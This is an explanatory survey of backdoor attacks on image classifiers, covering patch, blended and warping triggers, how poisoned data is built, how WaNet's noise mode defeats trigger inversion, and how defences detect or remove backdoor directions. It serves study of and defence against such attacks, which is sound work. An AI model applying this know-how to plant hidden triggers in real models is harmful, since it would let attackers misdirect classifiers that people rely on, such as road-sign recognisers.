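# Backdoor Triggers in Image Classifiers: Effects on Learned Features, Detection and Removal

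## What is a backdoor in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a few dozen kinds of road sign. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden rule inside such a network. When an image contains a particular change, called the trigger, the network outputs a class that an attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. The network works normally on all other images. The true class of an image that contains the trigger is called the source class.

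The simplest kind is the patch trigger, a small fixed pattern pasted over part of the picture, like a sticker on a road sign. Two subtler kinds spread over the whole image. A blended trigger faintly mixes in a second picture or a noise pattern, and a warping trigger bends the image slightly and smoothly. Neither leaves an odd-looking spot to search for, and a person glancing at the picture may well miss it.

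### From pixels to class scores

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for greyscale images and three for colour. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to produce its activations. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, the early layers slide small filters across the image and respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into shapes.

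*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first papers on backdoors, first uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale. Its network takes in 28 by 28 pixels. Two convolutional layers, each followed by an averaging step, reduce the image to 32 small maps, and a further layer turns those into 512 activations. The last layer turns the activations into ten scores, one per digit. The softmax function then rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the network outputs the digit with the largest number.

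Those 512 activations, just before the scores, are what researchers usually mean by the features of an image. If $h$ is the vector of features, the last layer computes for each class $k$ the score

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k,$$

where the weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$ come from training. The last layer only weighs and adds, so whatever separates a 3 from an 8 has to show in $h$ already. The same holds for a trigger. Take an image of source class $s$, and suppose the trigger shifts its features from $h$ to $h + d$. The target class $t$ overtakes $s$ once $(w_t - w_s)\cdot d$ exceeds $z_s - z_t$, the lead that $s$ had on the clean image (and $t$ must beat the remaining classes too). A glaring patch that leaves the features alone does nothing, while a change that nobody can see is enough if it moves the features far enough in the right direction.

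### BadNets, step by step

Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. That corner is dark in every clean MNIST image, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, gave them the labels they wanted and added them to the training set. Then they retrained the network without changing its architecture.

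Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels, summed over all training images. All the stamped images have a bright corner pixel, which perfectly predicts their label. Weights that respond to this pixel therefore lower the loss on the stamped images and barely raise it on the others, where the corner is dark. The training procedure cannot distinguish this pattern from a legitimate one. Gu and colleagues compare the result to two networks side by side, one that classifies the digit and one that detects the trigger, with a final switch between them. The attacker cannot add a second network because the user has fixed the architecture, but ordinary training finds weights that do both jobs in one network.

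Gu and colleagues tested backdoored networks on clean and stamped digits for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, each time mapping one source digit to one target digit. On clean digits, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. On stamped digits, the networks gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. Most later work instead maps stamped images of any class to the same target.

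They then used photographs of American road signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, either a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The three backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones, a drop of at most about three points. A real stop sign near their office, with a yellow Post-it on it, was classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the sticker was present.

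Retraining for a new task did not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker. The same sticker lowered the accuracy of a network that had never been backdoored by only 2.5 points.

Backdoors also work in models that are not deep networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests much simpler models, including logistic regression and random forests, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The models assigned between 96.7% and 100% of triggered images to the attacker's class, and their ordinary accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

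An owner who checks a new classifier on held-out images will see none of this, since none of those images carries the trigger.

### What the attacker controls

Few people make every part of a classifier themselves. Most collect images from the internet, rent computers for training, or download a trained network and adapt it. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of respondents used third-party weights.

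Dunnett and colleagues distinguish two threat models, or sets of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Under data poisoning, the attacker can alter only the training images and labels, and the victim trains the network. Under outsourced training, the attacker is stronger, controlling the whole training process and giving the victim the trained network. They place BadNets and the blended attack under data poisoning, and WaNet, the best-known warping attack, under outsourced training. A comparison of blending and warping may therefore also compare attackers of different strength.

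Later authors treat BadNets as data poisoning, presumably because the attack can be carried out through the training data alone. However, Gu and colleagues also allowed their attacker to change the training procedure, and in some of the MNIST runs they adjusted the step size and batch size to make training converge. In a third type of attack, the attacker edits the weights of a finished network directly and never touches the training images.

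Backdoor attacks also differ in how the poisoned images are labelled. In a dirty-label attack, such as BadNets, the poisoned images carry false labels. For example, a stamped stop sign might be labelled as a speed limit sign. Anyone who looks through the data can in principle spot the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, the attacker stamps only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so every image matches its label. According to *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defence, clean-label attacks are stealthier but succeed less often. One reason is that the network can learn to classify a stamped picture of a frog as "frog" from the frog itself, without relying much on the stamp.

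A clean-label attacker also cannot stamp more images than the target class contains. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defence, that poisoning an entire class in a dataset with 100 equal classes alters only 1% of the data.

### How to measure an attack

Researchers describe most experiments with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training images the attacker has altered. Benign accuracy, which many papers call clean accuracy, is the share of trigger-free test images the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class.

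Suppose an attacker works with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The attacker stamps a trigger on 500 training images and relabels them "frog", a poisoning rate of 1%. After training, the network classifies 9,400 of the clean test images correctly, so its benign accuracy is 94%. A tester then stamps the trigger on the 9,000 test images that don't show frogs. If the network classifies 8,910 of them as "frog", the attack success rate is 99%.

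*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack success rate over the whole test set, including the target class, which is frogs in this example. By that definition, a network with no backdoor would score about 10% here because it recognises frogs. Including the frogs barely changes the rate for an attack that succeeds 99% of the time, but it matters a good deal when assessing a claim that a defence has reduced the rate to a few per cent.

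Definitions of the poisoning rate also vary. Dunnett and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the number of clean images instead of the total. If an attacker alters 10,000 of 50,000 images, the rate is 20% by the definition above and 25% by theirs. The difference is negligible at the rates researchers use most often, which Abad and colleagues found to be 1% and 5%.

### The datasets

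The same few image collections come up throughout this research, CIFAR-10 most of all.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size (pixels) | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, people, objects, scenes | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 |
| SVHN | digits from house numbers | 32 × 32 | 10 | 73,257 |
| GTSRB | German road signs | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 | 43 | 39,209 |
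| Tiny ImageNet | animals, objects, scenes | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Imagenette | ten easily distinguished kinds of object and animal | varies | 10 | about 9,500 |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size and number of training images as CIFAR-10, but Krizhevsky notes that it divides them among 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Some of its classes are also closely related, such as maple, oak and willow.

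Netzer, Wang and colleagues cropped the digits in the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset from Google Street View photographs. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, they describe wide variation in font, colour and lighting within each class, but a task much simpler than general object recognition. Human accuracy is about 98%. Most house numbers have more than one digit, so a neighbouring digit often appears at the edge of a crop. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* also mentions these distracting digits. They matter for backdoors because a network trained on SVHN must learn to ignore clear, digit-shaped material that has no bearing on the label. The dataset also includes 531,131 easier digits as optional training data.

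The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 39,209 training images, according to Hugging Face, but they show only roughly 1,300 physical signs because the images come in runs of 30 pictures of the same sign. Some classes have more images than others, and experimenters normally rescale all the images to one size before training.

Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette are both subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Tiny ImageNet keeps 200 of the classes and shrinks the images. Imagenette keeps only ten classes, chosen to be easy to tell apart, and its images are closer to their original resolution. So "a harder dataset" can mean one with more classes, larger images, fewer examples per class or more variety within a class, and a dataset can be harder in one of these ways without being harder in the others.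 For example, Imagenette has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but far more detail in each image.

### Where a defender can act

A defender can act on the training data, the trained model or the incoming image, and has different information at each stage.

A defender who has the training data also has any poisoned images mixed in with it. The defender can try to find and remove the poisoned images, or train in a way that keeps the network from learning the trigger. Many filters for poisoned images compare images by their features, so the defender must first train a network on the suspect data to get those features.

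Someone who downloads a finished model has the weights but usually no poisoned image, and cannot know whether a trigger exists or what it looks like. This defender may try to decide whether the model has a backdoor, to reconstruct the trigger, or to remove the backdoor while keeping the benign accuracy. Nearly 60% of the defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues work at this stage, after training, while 33% change the training itself and under 5% act before training or combine stages. Dunnett and colleagues assume in their experiments that the defender has the weights and a small set of clean images. Abad and colleagues doubt that someone who downloads a public model will have any of its original training data, and consider fresh images of the same kind a more realistic requirement.

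Last, the operator of a running classifier can examine each image as it arrives. If an attack is under way, the operator has an image that contains the trigger, which someone with only the weights never has. But the operator has to decide quickly, often from a single image, and every false alarm turns away a legitimate user.

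## How are blended and warping triggers made?

A blended trigger adds content from a second picture, while a warping trigger only moves what is already in the photograph. The two triggers therefore affect different parts of an image, and only the blend leaves much the same pattern on every photograph.

### Blending

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried blending on face recognition. The attacker takes a trigger picture of the same size as the photograph and forms a weighted average of the two at every pixel:

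$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,t.$$

Here $x$ is a pixel of the photograph, $t$ is the pixel at the same place in the trigger picture, $x'$ is the result, and $a$ is the opacity, between 0 and 1. Suppose the photograph's pixel has a brightness of 0.60 and the trigger's pixel has a brightness of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At an opacity of 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50. In a colour image, the same formula applies to each of the three colour values.

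Subtracting the original pixel shows what the blend has added:

$$x' - x = a\,t - a\,x.$$

The first part, $a\,t$, is the same in every image. The second part fades the photograph slightly, so it depends on the photograph. The two can be equally large at a single pixel, but averaged over many photographs, the fading becomes a nearly even dimming, while the pattern is unchanged. To a good approximation, blending therefore adds the same faint picture to every image.

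Chen and colleagues used two pictures as triggers, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, in which each pixel has its own random value. They blended the cartoon into training images at opacities of 0.02 and 0.05, and the noise at 0.1 and 0.2. An opacity of 0.02 changes a pixel's brightness by at most about 5 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. At 0.2 the cartoon is plainly visible, but the noise is still hard to notice, probably because it has no recognisable outline. The training set had around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding 115 images with noise at 0.2 gave an attack success rate above 97%, although the test images for that figure had a stronger blend than the training images.

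The network had learned the specific trigger picture. Blending in a different pattern never activated the backdoor, and the network always assigned the trigger picture to the target class, even without a face behind it.

Blending in Hello Kitty or noise at an opacity of 0.1 to 0.2 has since become the usual test case. For example, *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used the cartoon on CIFAR-10 and noise on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, both at 0.1. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate was 98.25% on CIFAR-10 and 95.57% on the ImageNet subset. The paper's version of the formula also lets the opacity vary from pixel to pixel, so setting it to 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else produces a patch trigger.

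### Building a warp

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp as its trigger because people easily spot foreign content in a picture but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions. The warp is elastic, meaning that each part of the image shifts by a slightly different amount and the shifts vary smoothly across the image. Nguyen and Tran ruled out rotations and changes of perspective because moving the camera produces those too, so a clean photograph from another angle could look just like a triggered one.

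The attacker builds a warping field, which lists a shift for each pixel, and applies the same field to every image. The attacker starts with a coarse grid of $k \times k$ control points spaced evenly over the image (16 points with Nguyen and Tran's default of $k=4$). Each point gets two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for the horizontal shift and one for the vertical.

Some random draws contain larger numbers than others, so the next step brings them all to a common size. If $A$ is the whole set of random numbers, the control shifts are

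$$P = s \cdot \frac{A}{\text{mean of } |A|},$$

where $s$ is the strength, by default 0.5. Take just four of the numbers: 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.7. Their average size, ignoring signs, is 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.25, −0.75, 1.25 and −1.75, with an average size of 1, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.125, −0.375, 0.625 and −0.875. Whatever the draw, the control shifts have an average size of exactly $s$. Individual points can still move well over that.

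Bicubic interpolation, a standard method for enlarging pictures smoothly, then stretches the small grid to the size of the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, four control points cover 32 pixels in each direction, so neighbouring pixels get almost the same shift. The last step trims any shift that would reach beyond the border, because such shifts would leave a suspicious black margin. According to Nguyen and Tran, the warp is almost invisible when $k$ is below 6 and $s$ is below 0.75.

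To apply the field, the program looks up the shifted position in the old image for each pixel of the new one. That position usually falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation computes the new pixel's value as a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with nearer pixels weighted more heavily. This operation is standard in neural network software. One version is ONNX's *GridSample*, in which positions run from −1 to 1 across the image.

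If a warp shifts a pixel with a brightness of 0.2 a quarter of a pixel to the right, and its right-hand neighbour has a brightness of 0.8, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If both have a brightness of 0.5, the warp leaves the pixel unchanged. The quarter-pixel shift is an illustration, since Nguyen and Tran do not give $s$ in pixels.

### Why a warp acts at edges

The two cases follow from a general rule. Let $m(p)$ be the shift at position $p$. The warped image is $x'(p) = x(p + m(p))$. For a small shift, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

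$$x'(p) - x(p) \approx \nabla x(p) \cdot m(p),$$

where the gradient $\nabla x$ measures how fast the brightness rises in the horizontal and vertical directions. In the example the brightness rises by 0.6 per pixel and the shift is 0.25 pixels, so the change is 0.15, which takes 0.2 to 0.35. The rule becomes inaccurate where the shift is large compared with the detail in the image.

A warp changes an image mostly at edges and in texture, and hardly at all in a clear sky. The effect also depends on the direction of the warp. Shifting the vertical edge of a lamp post sideways alters the pixels there, while shifting it up or down does almost nothing. Whether the pixels become brighter or darker depends on the photograph. The same sideways shift that brightens the left edge of a white post on a dark background darkens the left edge of a black post on a white background.

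*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) accordingly classes WaNet's trigger, but not the blended trigger, as sample-specific, meaning that it differs from image to image. WaNet applies the same warping field to every image, but the resulting change in the pixels differs. Averaged over many photographs, that change is roughly the shift times the gradient of the average photograph. The average photograph is a blur with few edges, so most of the change cancels. The average change from a blend still shows the trigger picture. A blended trigger can also exist without a photograph behind it, as the test with the bare pattern showed, whereas warping a plain grey square leaves it unchanged.

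### Noise mode

Nguyen and Tran first trained networks in the ordinary way, on clean images and on warped images with the target label. Both benign accuracy and attack success rate were high, but the networks had not learned the warp itself. The evidence came from trigger inversion, a search for a change that sends many images to one class. For the class "airplane" on CIFAR-10, a clean network required a large, airplane-shaped pattern, while the backdoored network required only a few scattered points. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the backdoored network was responding to pixel-level artifacts left by the warping.

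Resampling is a likely source of such artifacts. For example, a quarter-pixel shift turns a row of finely textured pixels with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 into 0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65, which halves the contrast. Almost any warp by a fraction of a pixel softens fine texture in this way. If every softened image in the training set has the target label, softness predicts that label as well as the exact shape of the warp does.

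Noise mode removes this shortcut. During training, each image has a 70% chance of staying unchanged, a 10% chance of receiving the attacker's warp and the target label, and a 20% chance of receiving the warp plus a random extra shift at every pixel while keeping its true label. The randomly shifted images also contain resampling artifacts, so the artifacts no longer predict the target class. To fit all the labels, the network has to respond to the attacker's exact warp and ignore disturbed versions of it. The trigger inversion method that had exposed the earlier networks did not flag those trained with noise mode.

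An attacker who uses noise mode alters about 30% of the training images, but researchers usually count only the 10% with the target label as poisoned. In BackdoorBench, a public collection of attack and defence programs, *attack.Wanet* has separate settings for the poisoning rate and the "cross ratio", which corresponds to the noise images.

Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different random field, to check that the attack's success did not depend on the field chosen. Benign accuracy averaged 94.42% and the attack success rate 99.40%. On images with randomly disturbed warps, the networks gave the true class 93.16% of the time, which shows that random disturbance switches the backdoor off. The spread between fields was under half a percentage point on all three measures. The result for disturbed warps is weaker evidence of how the network would respond to an entirely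 different smooth warp, since the images in noise mode start from the attacker's own field.

### Can people see the difference?

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot the triggers, using 25 road signs from GTSRB. They made 25 altered copies for each of five triggers, mixed each set with the originals and asked 40 people to judge whether each image was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per trigger, and the fooling rate is the share that were wrong. The participants had learned beforehand how each attack works and what to look for.

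| Trigger | Altered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Faint stripes (SIG) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection (ReFool) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

Participants found warping far harder to spot than any other trigger, but they still recognised more than 60% of the warped signs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The signs they caught most often included a circular one that was no longer quite round and one with a slightly curved right edge. Road signs have simple, familiar outlines, so a warp may be easier to notice on them than on a frog or a dog.

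The blend's poor result does not necessarily apply to every blended trigger, because visibility depends on the opacity and on the picture blended in, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared the cartoon with noise. The people in the test were also prepared and inspected the images one after another. Someone skimming 50,000 thumbnails is unlikely to look as closely.

Both triggers normally require access to the image file, because an attacker can't blend a cartoon into a physical scene. Chen and colleagues considered this a practical weakness of blending, so they turned to glasses, which a person can wear, as a trigger. A warp can survive being photographed again, at least under some conditions. Nguyen and Tran photographed 50 warped images on a screen with a phone, and the attack still succeeded on 96% of them. When Wang and colleagues printed triggered images and photographed the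 prints, WaNet's success rate was 76% on a set of dog breeds and 20% on a set of food pictures.

### WaNet by data poisoning alone

Nguyen and Tran assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, and Wang and colleagues, like Dunnett and colleagues, classify WaNet as this kind of attack. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, list it among the data poisoning attacks instead. Huang and colleagues explain that both can be right because WaNet changes only the images, not the loss, the training schedule or the network architecture. An attacker can therefore prepare the warped images in advance, including those for noise mode, and hand over the finished dataset. BackdoorBench's program, by contrast, warps images during training.

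The prepared dataset was enough for the attack to work on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues kept the default grid, warping strength and share of noise images, and applied the attacker's warp and the target label to 5% of the training images. They measured an attack success rate of 98.64% and a benign accuracy of 94.29%.

The same recipe failed on the ImageNet subset, where the images are 224 pixels wide. Even with the strength doubled to 1 and noise mode switched off, the 4 × 4 grid gave a success rate of only 6.87%. A 32 × 32 grid reached 14.98%, a 128 × 128 grid 91.69%, and a 224 × 224 grid 96.22%. One possible reason, based on the first-order rule, is that an edge spreads over more pixels in a larger picture of the same scene, so the brightness changes less from one pixel to the next and a shift of the same number of pixels alters the image less.

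The setting that worked, a 224 × 224 grid, hardly produces a smooth warp. It has one control point for every pixel, so the grid needs no enlarging and neighbouring pixels shift independently. The trigger is therefore a fixed pixel-by-pixel jitter. When Huang and colleagues switched noise mode back on with this grid, the success rate fell from 96.22% to 31.72%. The drop is plausible because the network then had to distinguish the trigger's jitter from the same jitter with more added. Results for "WaNet" on CIFAR-10 and on this ImageNet subset thus describe rather different triggers.

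Larger images remain difficult even when the attacker controls training. Wang and colleagues ran BackdoorBench's WaNet on the dog and food pictures, also at 224 pixels and 5% poisoning. With ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, the attack succeeded on 99.57% of the triggered dog pictures, but benign accuracy was 66.53%, compared with 88.13% for a network with a blended trigger. On the food pictures, the success rate was 34.91% and benign accuracy was 67.08%, compared with 93.48% and 84.46% for the blended trigger. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect would notice such a shortfall in the first routine test.

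## What do these triggers change in the features a network learns?

A blended trigger adds nearly the same faint picture to every photograph, while a warp changes each photograph differently. Both must shift the features of very different images enough that the target class gets the highest score.

### The backdoor direction

The simplest way to describe that shift is to average it. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, take clean images that the network classifies correctly, apply the trigger to each one, and compute the mean features of both sets. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two means, scaled to length 1:

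$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean feature vectors of the triggered and clean images, and the double bars denote length. Computing this requires the trigger, so it is useful to researchers but not directly useful to someone who has only a suspect model.

If an image's features move a distance $s$ along $\hat d$, the score of class $k$ changes by $s\,(w_k \cdot \hat d)$, where $w_k$ holds that class's weights in the last layer. Suppose $w_k \cdot \hat d$ is 2 for the target class and 0 for the source class, and the source class leads the target by 6 points on the clean image. Each unit of shift adds 2 points to the target's score and leaves the source's unchanged, so the target overtakes the source once the shift exceeds 3. A shift of 4, for example,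 adds 8 points and puts the target ahead by 2.

The softmax function turns this steady increase in the score into an S-shaped curve in the probability. With only these two classes, the target class has a probability of 0.2% on the clean image, 12% at a shift of 2, 50% at 3 and 88% at 4.

Abad and colleagues found such a curve in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch. They moved the features of 100 clean images along the backdoor direction and measured the distance as a fraction of how far the trigger moves each image's features. The mean probability of the target class rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 0.6 of the full distance and nearly 100% at the full distance. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability varied considerably from image to image, as one would expect if some images start with a larger lead than others.

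The test shows that the average shift is enough to activate the backdoor. The trigger may still have other effects, since each image's shift has one part along the average direction and another part in other directions. Abad and colleagues assume that the part along the average direction is large whenever the attack succeeds, and that the rest hardly affects the target's score because feature space has so many dimensions. They ran this test only with a patch trigger, where a common shift is least surprising. They also argue that many different pixel changes can produce the same shift, which matters for removing backdoors.

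Before the formula appeared, *TrojanZoo* (2020), an evaluation of backdoor attacks and defences, described a backdoor as a shift in feature space that a nearly linear final stage passes on to the scores. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports an argument from earlier work that an almost perfectly poisoned network carries out its backdoor through an affine map (a linear map plus a constant).

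Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, studied 14 attacks and 12 defences and found that the defences often fail on certain attacks. Linearity is the property just described. Orthogonality means that the weight adjustments for learning the backdoor are nearly perpendicular to those for learning the ordinary task, so learning one barely disturbs the other. That would help explain why benign accuracy survives poisoning. Attacks have these two properties to different degrees. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that existing defences are weakest against attacks that are low in either one.

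### Where triggered images end up

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) studied where triggered images lie in feature space. They reasoned that because a trigger works on almost any picture, the activations that represent it must be independent of those that represent the picture's content.

To check this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including BadNets, WaNet and SIG's faint stripes, but not the blended trigger. In each network, they used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to an output, to select the 3% of neurons with the most influence on the backdoor. They then plotted the images on three axes, two for the main variation among clean images and the third for the combined strength of the selected neurons. Most triggered images had nearly the same value on the third axis, while the clean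 images did not.

Wang and colleagues call this flat region a hyperplane and write it as

$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot t\}.$$

The vector $a$ holds the activations, the mask $m$ has a 1 for each selected neuron and a 0 for the others, $t$ holds fixed values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An image is in $H$ if its selected neurons have the values in $t$. All its other neurons are free, so they can still represent a frog or a lorry. (Strictly, a hyperplane obeys one equation, whereas this set obeys one for each selected neuron.)

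The direction and the hyperplane are consistent with each other if clean images vary little along the backdoor direction. Suppose they all have a value of about 1 along it and the trigger adds about 4. The triggered images then all have values near 5, so they lie close to a plane perpendicular to the direction. If the clean images ranged from −5 to 5 instead, the same shift would spread the triggered ones from −1 to 9, and they would not form a plane. Abad and colleagues do describe little variation in the clean images outside the target class, which form a cloud that is thin along the backdoor direction.

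The evidence for the hyperplane is a set of three-dimensional plots of a feature space with hundreds of dimensions. The plotted neurons were chosen for their importance to the backdoor, which also makes a common height more likely. Even so, Wang and colleagues used the observation to build a detection method called FeatureRE.

### Directions in vision transformers

All these networks are convolutional. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether a single direction also controls the backdoor in a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a vector called a token. Attention layers move information between tokens, other layers process each token separately, and every layer adds its output to the tokens' running values. One extra token, the class token, gathers information from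 the whole image, and the network predicts the class from this token's final value.

Karayalçin and colleagues downloaded backdoored transformers from BackdoorBench. The models had been trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned. At each layer, they computed the mean difference between a model's activations on images with the trigger and on the same images without it. Adding this difference to a clean image's activations should switch on the backdoor, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should turn it off.

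In the 33 networks whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time, the triggers had an average success rate of 97.7%. Adding the difference to all tokens of a clean image made the network predict the target class 93.7% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered images raised the share classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%. Changing only the class token had less effect. Adding the difference then produced the target class 67.6% of the time, and subtracting it restored the true class 21.3% of the time.

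A stricter test removes the direction from the network's weights. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, each weight matrix $W$ that adds to the tokens becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W.$$

Subtracting this term removes the part of the matrix's output that lies along $\hat r$, so no layer can then add anything in that direction. The average attack success rate fell to 6.7%, while benign accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The networks classified triggered images correctly 64.7% of the time. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap between this figure and benign accuracy to the damage the trigger does to the image.

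The blended trigger on CIFAR-100 was the one exception. At 5% poisoning, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, while every other attack's fell below 5%. This may be because a cartoon spread over the image looks different in every patch. The transformer therefore has to detect a different piece at each position, and one direction may not cover them all.

The same contrast appears across the layers. With fixed triggers, such as BadNets and blending, adding the difference to all tokens worked best in the earliest layers, where each token still represents its own piece of the trigger. With WaNet, a fixed addition in the early layers did not match the trigger's own success rate. This makes sense because a warp has no common effect on the pixels. A common change appears several layers later, and the warp's direction then reaches the class token earlier than a fixed trigger's does. Karayalçin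 and colleagues explain that this happens because the network can recognise the small disturbance within each patch separately. They saw a similar contrast between BadNets and WaNet in two other types of transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet.

They also computed adversarial examples, images with tiny pixel changes chosen to make the network err. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, 128 of 3,200 such images (4%) reached the WaNet network's target class. The pixel changes had moved these images largely along the backdoor direction. In one of the middle layers, the mean cosine similarity between their shift and that direction was 0.72, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For the images that ended up in other classes, it was −0.18. Only 7 of the 3,200 images reached the blended network's target class, too few for a useful comparison. Small pixel changes can evidently reproduce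 the effect of a warp inside the network more easily than the effect of a blended cartoon.

Most of this work requires the trigger, but one method in the study needs only the network's weights. Early layers of a clean network are unlikely to favour a single class directly, so the method measures how strongly their output weights align with each class's weights in the last layer, then sums the large values to score each class. If the top score exceeds the second by more than three standard deviations of the remaining scores, the method flags the top-scoring class as a target. For example, if the top score is 50, the second is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, the gap is 42, or 10.5 standard deviations.

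The method detected WaNet and BppAttack, an attack that slightly coarsens the colours, with many different thresholds and numbers of layers. It takes about a minute per network and uses no images. It failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN's, which are plainly visible, even though it detected WaNet's, which people struggle to see. Karayalçin and colleagues concede that an attacker who fully controls training could evade it fairly easily.

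### Footprints in three places

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) study this contrast between the picture and the network much more broadly in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measuring ten attacks on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette). They call any measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour a footprint, and look for footprints in the image, the features and the parameters (the network's weights and channels).

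The attacks include BadNets, blending, WaNet and BppAttack. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are designed to keep triggered images close to clean ones in feature space. Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks, DFST changes an image's style, and DFBA edits the weights of a trained network. Tajalli and colleagues ran most attacks at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%, always with the first class as the target. This gave 76 ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10 they also trained VGG16, another convolutional network, and ViT-Small, a vision transformer.

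On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, both triggers worked, but they had very different effects on the learned features. The attack success rate was 99.8% for blending and 98.5% for warping. Benign accuracy was 94.3% for blending and 93.4% for warping, compared with 94.7% for a clean network.

| Measure | Blending | Warping | Larger footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image similarity (SSIM) | 0.784 | 0.978 | blending |
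| Silhouette score | 0.473 | 0.382 | blending |
| Class-wise index (CDBI) | 0.738 | 0.641 | warping |
| Trigger-activated change | 3.05 | 10.7 | warping |
| Response × influence (TUP) | 3.68 | 9.30 | warping |

SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows and gives 1 for identical images. By this measure, the warp changes the picture far less than the blend does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change across an image's 3,072 colour values is about 0.075 for the blend and 0.015 for the warp. The largest change to any single value is similar, at 0.191 for the blend and 0.173 for the warp. The warp therefore makes a few large changes instead of the blend's small changes everywhere, as one would expect if the warp acts mainly at edges.

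#### Silhouette score

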